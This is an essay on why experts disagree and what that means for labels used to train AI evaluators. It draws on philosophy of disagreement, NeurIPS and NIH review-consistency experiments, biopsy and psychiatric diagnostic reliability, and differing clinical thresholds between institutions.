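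"Faultless" also has a weaker sense, in which someone is wrong but has reasoned as they should. Hu (2020) defends a version of this idea in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*. It suits forecasts well, since both psychiatrists might reason carefully from the same evidence and one could still be wrong about which reply will help. It may also suit values, since *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that people who believe in moral facts can allow for this kind of faultless moral disagreement. So if two careful doctors disagree about a patient's freedom to choose, that doesn't show that the question has no answer.

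If Kölbel's stronger account applies to the doctors' values, each label is correct from the perspective of the doctor who gave it. If the dataset leaves out the doctors' identities, nobody can tell whose perspective a prediction based on it represents.

### Concepts that people dispute by nature

Some disputes seem to last because of the concept involved. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines a sport in which teams bowl at targets, with no points, referees or seasons. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team specializes in speed, another in accuracy, others in swerve or spin. Each has supporters who call it "the champions" and try to convert everyone else, both to their team and to their idea of how to play. The dispute never ends, but Gallie thinks it can still be reasonable.

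He gives seven conditions for a concept of this kind and applies them to art. They also fit "significant research" fairly well:

| Condition | Art | Significant research |
|---|---|---|
| The term is one of praise | "A work of art" is usually a compliment | So is "significant" |
| The achievement has several parts | The work, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition | Novelty, rigour, usefulness, scope |
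| People can rank the parts differently | Critics have stressed each of them | Some reviewers put novelty first, others rigour |
| Nobody can foresee what will count later | New art forms appear | New fields and methods appear |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Critics defend their views against rivals | Reviewers do the same |
| All sides look back to a shared model | An artistic tradition | A field's landmark papers |
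| Competition plausibly improves the work | Rival styles stimulate one another | Rival schools expose each other's weak points |

Gallie's sixth condition answers the objection that the supporters are just confused and their teams are playing different games. He replies that the teams are playing the same game if they all developed their styles by imitating the same admired predecessor, whose play combined speed, accuracy and the other qualities. He concedes that art fits this condition imperfectly because it has several independent traditions.

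The objection suggests a check on labels. If one reviewer uses "significant" to mean "likely to be cited" and another to mean "likely to be true", they are answering different questions, and a developer should collect the answers separately. If they share a model of good work but rank its parts differently, separate questions will show where they differ without ending the dispute. Some scientific disputes do end. Gallie notes that researchers share methods for deciding between hypotheses and that most theories are eventually rejected. The truth of a finding is therefore not contested in his sense, even if its significance is.

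Gallie argues that evidence can make it rational for one person to change sides in such a dispute without obliging everyone to. In his example, a brilliant performance by one team's fast bowlers may convert a wavering supporter of another team, impress that team's loyal supporters and make more distant rivals take notice. Much of what an expert can teach is therefore in the reasons for a verdict, which a label alone omits.

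"Good care" has a similar structure. Both psychiatrists belong to a tradition that values protecting patients and respecting their choices, but they rank these differently. On Gallie's account, a single label records the side one doctor took at one time. An evaluator trained on it would keep favoring that side after the profession's view had changed.

A rubric doesn't necessarily settle the dispute. Hume observed that all critics praise elegance and simplicity but turn out to mean different things by them when they discuss particular works. Dr Adams and Dr Brown could both endorse the criterion "respects the person's autonomy" and still disagree about whether the directive reply meets it.

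### Which expert to trust

A developer who isn't a psychiatrist must choose whose labels to use without being able to judge the verdicts directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence available to a novice in this position:

- **The experts' arguments.** A novice may be unable to follow them, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing.
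- **Agreement from other experts.**
- **Appraisals of the experts by others**, including degrees and professional credentials.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had funded.
- **Track records.**

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for choosing between experts. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. A psychiatrist's forecasts can be checked the same way if somebody records what happens to the patients. The doctors' values can't be, because no later event shows how much weight a person's freedom to decide deserved. Goldman defines expertise in terms of having true beliefs, so his tests help only where there is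 a truth to find. Even there, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) casts doubt on whether novices can reliably make a better justified choice between experts.

### Why ten pupils of one teacher count for less

Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose half the people a psychiatrist assesses are in danger, and the psychiatrist says "in danger" for 80% of those who are and 20% of those who aren't. One such verdict makes the odds of danger 4 to 1. If ten equally accurate psychiatrists independently say "in danger" for the same person, each verdict multiplies the odds by four, bringing them to about a million to one.

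Now suppose that one of the ten taught the other nine, who repeat whatever their teacher says. They would have agreed just as readily if the teacher had been wrong, so their verdicts add nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. In general, a pupil's agreement multiplies the odds by:

P(pupil agrees, if the teacher is right) / P(pupil agrees, if the teacher is wrong)

If each pupil agrees with 90% of the teacher's correct verdicts and 75% of the mistaken ones, each pupil's agreement multiplies the odds that the teacher is right by 1.2. Nine agreeing pupils then raise those odds from 4:1 to about 21:1, if they don't also copy one another. Two independent psychiatrists who agreed would have given odds of 16:1, so all ten verdicts are worth little more than two independent ones.

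Goldman shows that pupils can add no weight to their teacher's verdict even if they don't always follow it. A pupil who follows the teacher only 40% of the time still adds nothing if they are as likely to follow a mistake as a correct verdict. But a pupil who has tested the teacher's reasons against possible objections, and would have caught some of the mistakes, does add weight. A smaller group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group whose views come from a common source.

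Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is less secure when followers choose their teacher. If capable students tend to seek out reliable teachers, a large following is some evidence that a teacher is reliable, even if the students then repeat everything they hear.

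### Whether experts should move towards each other

Panels often discuss a case before they settle on a label, so each expert has to decide how far to give way. Philosophers usually consider this question for epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After enough disagreements, that friend could conclude that they were the better judge without checking a single race. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks each friend should put their own chance of being right at 50% when they disagree.

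Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, considers two doctors who differ over a seriously ill patient. One theory of the illness is simpler and the other fits the data slightly better. The doctors weigh simplicity and fit differently, so one gives the simpler theory a 65% chance and the other gives it 35%. The simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment. The doctor who favors that theory might say that both opinions are equally reasonable and give the treatment anyway. Christensen thinks this position is unstable. If the colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally just as accurate, the doctor has no reason to think their own opinion is more accurate this time, and shouldn't inflict the pain on the basis of that opinion.

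Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident of a claim and the other slightly less. Each has always regarded the other's level of confidence as reasonable, so it is hard to see why meeting should oblige them to change their own. To avoid this example, a defender of equal weight would have to hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, which is a very strong claim. Kelly would instead weigh a peer's opinion together with the original evidence, so someone who read the evidence well may have to change their confidence less than someone who read it badly. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, objects that some peers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who holds it should become less confident of it.

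Kelly's example is persuasive when the difference is small, but less so when it is large enough to change a patient's treatment. If Dr Adams puts the chance of immediate danger at 80%, Dr Brown puts it at 40%, and their past assessments have been equally accurate, 60% is a sensible label.

The doctors' values are harder to average. Elga himself points out that people on opposite sides of a moral dispute often don't regard each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion. The equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway towards Beth's position. Dr Adams may likewise think Dr Brown is wrong about compulsory treatment and about when to break a patient's confidence.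 In that case, neither doctor would have a reason to accept a label halfway between their views on directiveness.

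## Experiments that give the same work to independent experts

Dr Adams and Dr Brown are invented, but researchers have often given two or more real experts the same paper, biopsy or glass of wine to judge without conferring, and counted how often their verdicts matched.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence took about a tenth of the 1,678 papers submitted to NeurIPS and sent each one to two committees. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and help decide which papers to accept, by hand so that both groups covered every subject. The reviewers didn't know which papers were in the experiment, but the area chairs did. Cortes predicted beforehand that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

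By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become a lottery. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, this time without telling the area chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both committees accepted** | 22 | 99 |
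| **Only one accepted** | 43 | 203 |
| **Both rejected** | 101 | 462 |
| **Authors withdrew after the first reviews** | not counted | 118 |
| **Total** | 166 | 882 |

The 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. But the 23% counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although no committee decided on them. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 27%, compared with 39% for random decisions. Both committees would probably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers, so the true rate is between 23% and 27%. The 27% figure is the fairer one to compare with 2014, and it doesn't suggest that growth made the decisions less consistent.

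The 27% split means the two committees agreed on 73% of the 764 papers. Because both rejected most papers, a rule that rejected everything would have matched a committee's decision slightly more often, on 74%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.31.

The result that most alarmed researchers was that, in both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). Random decisions would have produced a 77% rejection rate in 2021. The 2014 figure is based on only 43 or 44 acceptances per committee, and Cortes and Lawrence think the share of accepted papers that would survive a second review could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment had almost five times as many acceptances, and its share was 49.4%, near the middle of that range.

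The committees agreed less about which papers were best. They could recommend a paper for a full talk (an oral), a shorter highlighted slot (a spotlight) or a poster. One committee chose 29 papers for orals and spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that if the conference had accepted only orals and spotlights, one committee would have rejected 88.8% of the papers the other accepted.

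In the actual experiment, the other committee matched 6 of the 54 oral or spotlight recommendations, reduced 22 to posters and rejected 26, so it did not turn down 88.8% of these papers. Even so, a paper that one committee recommended for an oral or spotlight had a 48% risk of rejection by the other, only slightly lower than the 51% risk for a paper recommended for a poster.

Some of this disagreement would happen with any noisy score, because the best papers differ so little that a small error can reorder them. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, if scores followed a bell curve, two committees that each picked their top 3% would share about a quarter of their picks, but these committees shared about a ninth. The numbers are small, so the difference could be luck. It may also reflect that committees chose spotlights partly for their interest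 to a broad audience, and not only for their scores.

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that decisions would be more arbitrary at a more selective conference. If the committees had also rejected every poster that an area chair had marked as a possible rejection, they would have accepted 16% of the papers, and each committee would have rejected 63% of the other's choices. If they had instead also accepted the papers marked as possible acceptances, they would have accepted 34% of the papers and rejected 43% of each other's choices.

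### Why the committees split

After the decisions, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the area chair thought the other committee had been right.

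Some splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof, or earlier work very close to the paper's, and the other had missed it. More careful reading could fix a split of that kind. In other cases, experts had seen the same limitations but disagreed about how much they mattered. Accept and reject labels don't distinguish between these two kinds of split.

On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. Developers sometimes discard items on which raters disagree, hoping to get cleaner labels. Applied within either committee, that filter would have kept all 24 papers, each labeled with whichever decision that committee reached.

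Authors in the experiment received two sets of reviews and were supposed to answer each independently, but for 50 papers they replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores. This could have created some disagreement, but not much, because the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers.

In a survey the same year, the organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. Roughly a third of the time, the co-authors disagreed about which paper was better, so unfamiliarity with the work does not fully explain why experts disagree.

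### Grant proposals and the problem of a narrow range

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals. The reviewers showed no agreement about which proposals were better. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

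Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned a proposal's strengths and weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did it differently. The same weaknesses might worsen a proposal's score by one point with one reviewer and by three with another.

However, all 25 proposals had won funding, some at the first attempt and the rest after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that this selection alone could produce an ICC of zero. Excluding weak proposals removes most of the differences between proposals, while the reviewers vary as much as before, so the ICC falls.

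Measured agreement between reviewers can fall when only the top proposals are counted. For 72 proposals reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.37. For the top 55, the variance between proposals fell to 0.015 while the variance within them was 0.386, so the ICC was 0.015/0.401, or about 0.04. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the ICC was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for an average of three.

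This objection is strong, but Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration exaggerates it somewhat. They selected the top proposals using the same scores that they then tested for agreement, which lowers the measured agreement more than selecting on separate scores would. Pier and colleagues used proposals that earlier NIH panels had selected. Suppose those panels had funded the top 18% of a pool with normally distributed scores and an ICC of 0.34. The ICC among the funded proposals would be about 0.10 if the panels had picked the best proposals perfectly, and about 0.21 if they had been only as reliable as an average of three reviewers.

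Pier and colleagues' interval includes the first value but not the second. Their result is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank proposals that have already passed a hard test. It isn't evidence that peer review in general is arbitrary, although other researchers have cited it for that claim.

A narrow range can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European funding scheme, found very high agreement among reviewers and suggests that the quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. This explanation makes sense if agreement means closeness in points, because three reviewers who all score between 85 and 95 are close even if they rank the proposals in completely different orders.

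### What discussion does to agreement

The same project also studied what happens when reviewers meet, using four panels modelled on the NIH's that discussed overlapping sets of proposals. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

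Reviewers within each panel came to agree, but the panels did not agree with one another. Reviewers spent part of the meetings comparing what their scores meant, such as whether a given weakness deserved a 2 or a 4. Panels that did this more converged more. This pattern is tentative because there were only four panels, but the gap between 0.67 and −0.05 is large.

This kind of error within a committee could explain why the two NeurIPS committees' averages matched less well in 2014 than the variance model predicts. Discussion doesn't always have this effect. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Discussion didn't bring separate groups much closer together in either case. A developer who measured agreement only within one of the NIH-style panels would have thought the labels far more reliable than they were.

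Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to examine whether disagreement was linked to the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, or the depth of the review. Several of these factors were linked to disagreement, but most of the effects were small.

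### Biopsies and psychiatric interviews

Pathologists have a more definite question to answer than reviewers do. Elmore, Longton, Carney and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, tested 115 of them from eight US states. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, working alone from one slide per case. Three leading specialists had already diagnosed every case independently and then met to settle their differences. The pathologists gave the specialists' diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, but the rate varied greatly with the type of case:

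| Specialists' diagnosis | Same diagnosis | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign, without atypia** | 87% | – | 13% |
| **Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer)** | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| **DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts)** | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| **Invasive cancer** | 96% | 4% | – |

Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many hard cases, and atypia made up 30% of the test set, so the 75.3% overall agreement rate doesn't describe everyday practice. The rates for each diagnosis are more useful, and the one for atypia is poor. Pathologists can rate atypia as either too mild or too severe, but that explains only part of the problem, because the 35% of readings that were too mild alone exceed the total error rate for any other diagnosis.

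Practice helped a little. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the specialists 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Before they met, all three specialists agreed on only 75% of the cases, and on atypia their individual diagnoses matched their later consensus 80% of the time.

In the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual of mental disorders, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, from a few hours to two weeks apart. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) summarises the results for 23 diagnoses. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.79 for the most reliable diagnoses and below 0.20 for the least reliable. Major depression, one of the most common reasons to see a psychiatrist, had a kappa of 0.28, even though the manual lists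 its criteria.

Clinicians don't account for all of that disagreement. A patient may mention suicidal thoughts to one interviewer and not the other, or may feel better the following week. The trials also recruited existing psychiatric patients, so clinicians had to tell depression from anxiety, bipolar disorder and other conditions that resemble it, which is harder than telling depressed people from healthy ones. As with the funded grant proposals, low agreement on a difficult group is weak evidence of how much the same experts would agree on a broader one.

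### The same judge twice

Saravanan and colleagues calculate the lasting part of a disagreement by subtracting how often judges disagree with themselves from how often they disagree with each other.

Jackson, Frederick, Pepe and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, measured how often pathologists agreed with themselves and with each other on breast biopsies. Pathologists read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart, long enough to forget most of them. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but for only 53% of atypia cases. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time.

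Different pathologists disagreed about atypia 57% of the time, and a single pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time. Most of the disagreement comes from pathologists who can't reproduce their own diagnosis, and only about 10 points come from pathologists who hold different standards. This is fairly good news for anyone collecting labels, since averaging several readings of each slide would remove much of the inconsistency in individual pathologists' readings.

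Wine judges also rate the same wine inconsistently. Robert Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted a series of 30 wines without knowing that three of the glasses came from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges put all three glasses in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold.

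A judge's taste doesn't change during one tasting, so these differences can't reflect a considered preference for one style. The order of the wines or a tired palate is a more likely cause. Hodgson also found that only about half of the panels gave awards that reflected the wine alone. An evaluator trained on medals from the other panels would learn partly from chance features of the tasting.

Hamilton's remark that the grant reviewers were consistent with themselves refers only to how they turned weaknesses into scores. They might have found different weaknesses on a second reading.

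### Whether experts agree about failures

Some of the evidence for the common claim that experts can recognise bad work but not the best work depends on how agreement is measured. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of grant reviewers and found that they agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones. But their scores were further apart for the poorer applications. Reviewers who gave 3 and 4, on a scale where 5 is worst, agreed not to fund even though their scores differed by a point.

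The NeurIPS results show how this can mislead. In 2014 each committee rejected about 82% of the papers that the other rejected but accepted only half of those that the other accepted. Both figures reflect the same 43 split decisions, but each committee rejected more than 120 papers and accepted only 43 or 44, so the splits lowered the agreement rate much more for acceptances. A conference that accepted three quarters of its papers could have the same number of splits and appear good at recognising good papers and bad at recognising bad ones.

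Erosheva and colleagues provide a fairer test. When they started with the best NIH applications and added progressively weaker ones, the ICC stayed at zero until they had included about 70% of the pool. When they started with the worst and added better ones, it rose above zero after about 45%. Reviewers therefore agreed more on how to rank weak applications than strong ones. The scale may explain part of the difference, if most good applications receive one of the top two or three marks. Hodgson similarly found that individual judges were more consistent with themselves about wines they disliked.

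Breast biopsies show a different pattern. Pathologists recognised healthy tissue and invasive cancer, the two ends of the range, but had trouble with the cases in between. An invasive cancer has features that a pathologist can point to on the slide, while a paper has no comparable features that mark it as one of the year's best.

Film criticism is different again. Alan Agresti and Larry Winner (1997), in *Evaluating Agreement and Disagreement among Movie Reviewers*, compared the verdicts of Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert, two American critics who shared a television show, on 160 films:

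| | Ebert: against | Ebert: mixed | Ebert: for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Siskel: against** | 24 | 8 | 13 | 45 |
| **Siskel: mixed** | 8 | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| **Siskel: for** | 10 | 9 | 64 | 83 |
| **Total** | 42 | 30 | 88 | 160 |

Siskel and Ebert gave the same verdict on 63% of the films, with a kappa of 0.39. Ebert liked 13 of the 45 films that Siskel disliked, so the films' failures were far from obvious. When each verdict is compared with the other two combined, they agreed slightly more about favourable reviews (kappa 0.46) than unfavourable ones (0.38), and least about mixed ones (0.28). Two critics are weak evidence for a claim about criticism in general, but they show that experts don't always agree about failures.

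Experts in film and medicine, like peer reviewers, agree only weakly about middling work, but this finding can be partly circular. If work counts as middling just because experts gave it mixed verdicts, they are bound to disagree about it. Borgohain and Mariathas faced this problem with physicians' verdicts on answers from AI systems. Physicians split most over middling answers, and an answer's quality, measured by those same verdicts, explained about 8% of the disagreement. When the researchers measured quality without the verdicts on the answer in question, it explained 3%.

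The NeurIPS area chairs marked papers as borderline without knowing what the other committee thought, so their marks avoid the circularity. Excluding splits where an area chair had marked the paper as close to the other decision lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Uncertainty that an expert could report in advance accounts for about three in ten of the splits, while the rest came without that warning. A developer could collect reports of this uncertainty by adding one question to the form.

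### When both panels are wrong

Matching verdicts can hide mistakes that neither panel noticed. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 could flag a paper for an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Neither set flagged the remaining 840 papers, so the two sets agreed on 95% of all the duplicated papers.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method gives a rough estimate of how many papers the committees missed. The second committees flagged only 3 of the 23 papers that the first had flagged, or 13%. If they were equally likely to catch any paper that deserved a flag, their 22 flags covered about 13% of all such papers. That implies a total of about 170, of which both sets of committees missed more than 120. The estimate is shaky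 because it depends on an overlap of three papers and assumes that every flag was justified. If many flags were false alarms, the true total would be lower. The 95% agreement rate can't show which is the case.

The biopsy study used the specialists' consensus as the right answer, and one case shows how fragile that standard can be. The slide contained mostly DCIS, with a tiny area where the cancer had begun to invade the surrounding tissue. Two of the three specialists missed the invasion when working alone, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong label. At the meeting they looked again and confirmed the invasion. If the third specialist had missed it too, the study would have recorded a unanimous diagnosis of DCIS and counted every correct diagnosis of invasion as an overdiagnosis.

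## How standards differ between hospitals, journals and prizes

Two doctors can agree on every fact about a patient and still record opposite labels because their institutions use different thresholds. Neither has made a mistake, and each would give the same label again next month, so a developer who checked each doctor's labels for carelessness or inconsistency would find nothing wrong.

### One reading, two diagnoses

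American and European doctors would classify a blood pressure of 135/85 differently. An American doctor would record stage 1 hypertension, which the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) defines as a first number of 130–139 or a second number of 80–89. A European doctor would record "elevated blood pressure", because the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines* uses that category for 120–139 or 70–89 and starts hypertension at 140/90. An evaluator that learns to detect hypertension from both doctors' records gets conflicting labels for the same reading.

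The American rule is stricter than the European one for the first patient but more lenient for a patient with a reading of 118/75. That reading is normal in the United States, where normal means below 120/80, but elevated in Europe, because the second number is above 70. A conference can correct for a harsh reviewer by subtracting a fixed offset, but no single offset can correct for a difference that changes direction between patients.

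The European Society of Cardiology added "elevated blood pressure" to its guideline's title because cardiovascular risk rises continuously with pressure. It also cites growing evidence that medication helps people in the elevated range whose overall risk is high. An American and a European doctor might therefore prescribe the same drug to the same patient under different diagnoses. A developer who collected only the prescriptions would conclude that the doctors agreed and miss the conflict between their diagnoses.

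### A patient at 15% risk

Many treatment rules use a cut-off on estimated risk. Under the 2017 American guideline, for instance, people with no history of cardiovascular disease and a ten-year risk below 10% qualified for medication at a blood pressure of 140/90, while those at higher risk qualified at 130/80 (Gulati, 2025, *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance*).

A hypothetical example shows how such cut-offs affect training data. Hospital A treats everyone whose risk is above 10%, and hospital B treats everyone whose risk is above 20%. Both send the developer the same number of records, and at both hospitals the patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 30%.

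| Patient's risk | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled labels that say "treat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | Don't treat | Don't treat | 0% |
| **15%** | Treat | Don't treat | 50% |
| **25%** | Treat | Treat | 100% |

A third of the patients have a risk between 10% and 20%, and the two hospitals give opposite labels to patients in this range. Any model that doesn't use the hospital as an input will fail to match half of those labels, or a sixth of the total, so it can match at most 83% of the data even though both hospitals follow their rules perfectly. A logistic regression, which fits one smooth curve to all the records, would recommend treatment from a risk of 15%, a cut-off that neither hospital uses.

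If hospital A supplies 80% of the records and hospital B the rest, the single rule that best matches the pooled labels is A's. A model that learns this rule matches 93% of the pooled labels but disagrees with B's labels for a third of B's patients.

A more flexible model can match every label by detecting which hospital a record came from, perhaps from the layout of the notes or the make of the scanner, and applying that hospital's rule. It would get a perfect score on new records from A and B. At a third hospital, it would apply the rule of whichever hospital's records the new ones happened to resemble.

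Differences in treatment thresholds also cause errors in preference pairs. If a developer pairs a treated patient from A with an untreated patient from B, the label implies that the first was at greater risk. In one in eight such pairs, the first was at lower risk, as when A treats someone at 12% and B doesn't treat someone at 18%. Pairing patients within one hospital, as Xin and colleagues paired papers within one conference, avoids this error, but the pairs then contain no information about either hospital's threshold.

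### Mammograms in the United States and Britain

The best-known comparison of real institutions is a 2003 study of breast screening, in which Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared 5.5 million mammograms from the United States and England. UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003) reports that American radiologists recalled women for further tests about twice as often and that American women had two to three times as many open surgical biopsies, yet the two countries found cancer at similar rates. The researchers projected that 40–50% of American women would have at least one false alarm over ten years of screening, compared with 15% in England.

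Institutions had given the two groups of radiologists different instructions. The British health service set targets for finding many cancers while recalling few women. American rules required no particular way of reading a mammogram, and American radiologists had more reason to fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer. Tanner, whose news report on the study ran on CBS News, adds that British training courses covered which findings merit a recall.

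Recall rates are still higher in the United States than in Europe. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports recent American rates of about 10–12%, while organised European programmes generally aim for 3–7%. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study finds higher breast recall rates in US vs Denmark* describes a comparison in which the recall rate at a first screening was 17.6% in the United States and 3–4% in Denmark.

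A recall rate reflects a decision about how many false alarms to accept in order to find one more cancer. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026) estimates this trade-off for Dutch radiologists, who flag 2.26% of mammograms as abnormal. If they flagged ten more women per 1,000, they might find 0.29 more cancers, or one for every 34 extra recalls. If they flagged ten fewer, they would miss 0.65, or one for every 15 recalls avoided. Someone who thinks finding one more cancer early justifies 34 extra recalls should flag more women than the Dutch do, but no one can tell from the mammograms whether that judgment is right.

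However, a difference in recall rates doesn't prove a difference in standards. The radiologists may have seen different patients, or one group may have been better at reading mammograms. Giving both groups the same films would help to tell these explanations apart:

| If the countries differ only in | Then on the same films |
|---|---|
| **Patients** | Recall rates become equal |
| **Standards** | One group recalls more women and finds more cancers, but the groups do equally well at the same false-alarm rate |
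| **Skill** | One group finds more cancers at the same false-alarm rate |

Esserman, Cowley and colleagues (2002), in *Improving the accuracy of mammography*, gave the same 60 films to 194 British and 60 American radiologists. They estimated the share of cancers each reader would find if 10% of healthy women got a false alarm (a specificity of 0.90). British readers would find 78.5%. Americans who read many mammograms would find 75.6%, those who read a moderate number 70.2%, and those who read few 64.8%.

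Part of the gap between the countries was therefore due to skill. An American who reads few films has to recall more women to find as many cancers, so that reader's recorded recall decisions partly reflect weaker reading. Americans who read many films performed nearly as well as the British, so if they recall far more women in practice, a difference in standards or patients is the more likely reason. The comparison may slightly favour the British because the films came from their health service's own training test.

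The patients also differed. Britain invites women every three years, while many Americans go every year or two, so each British screening has more new cancers to find. Britain's similar detection rate is therefore less impressive than it looks. Screening intervals can't explain the gap at first screenings, where Tanner gives recall rates of 14.4% in America and 7.6% in Britain for women aged 50 to 54. But many American women start in their forties, so those first screened at 50 to 54 may be unusual.

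### X-ray models at other hospitals

When a developer moves a model trained on one hospital's labels to another hospital, all of these differences apply. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from both sources and from Indiana. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

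| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| **Both** | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of their images but a much lower AUC on either hospital's images alone. The mixture was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking patients only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861.

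A model can easily do something similar, because it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another model to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether models exploit this, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model had learned to recognise the hospital at the expense of recognising the disease.

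The original gap between 34.2% and 1.2% had at least two causes. Mount Sinai's patients were mostly inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The researchers' software also labelled Mount Sinai's images more liberally, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues couldn't say how much each contributed.

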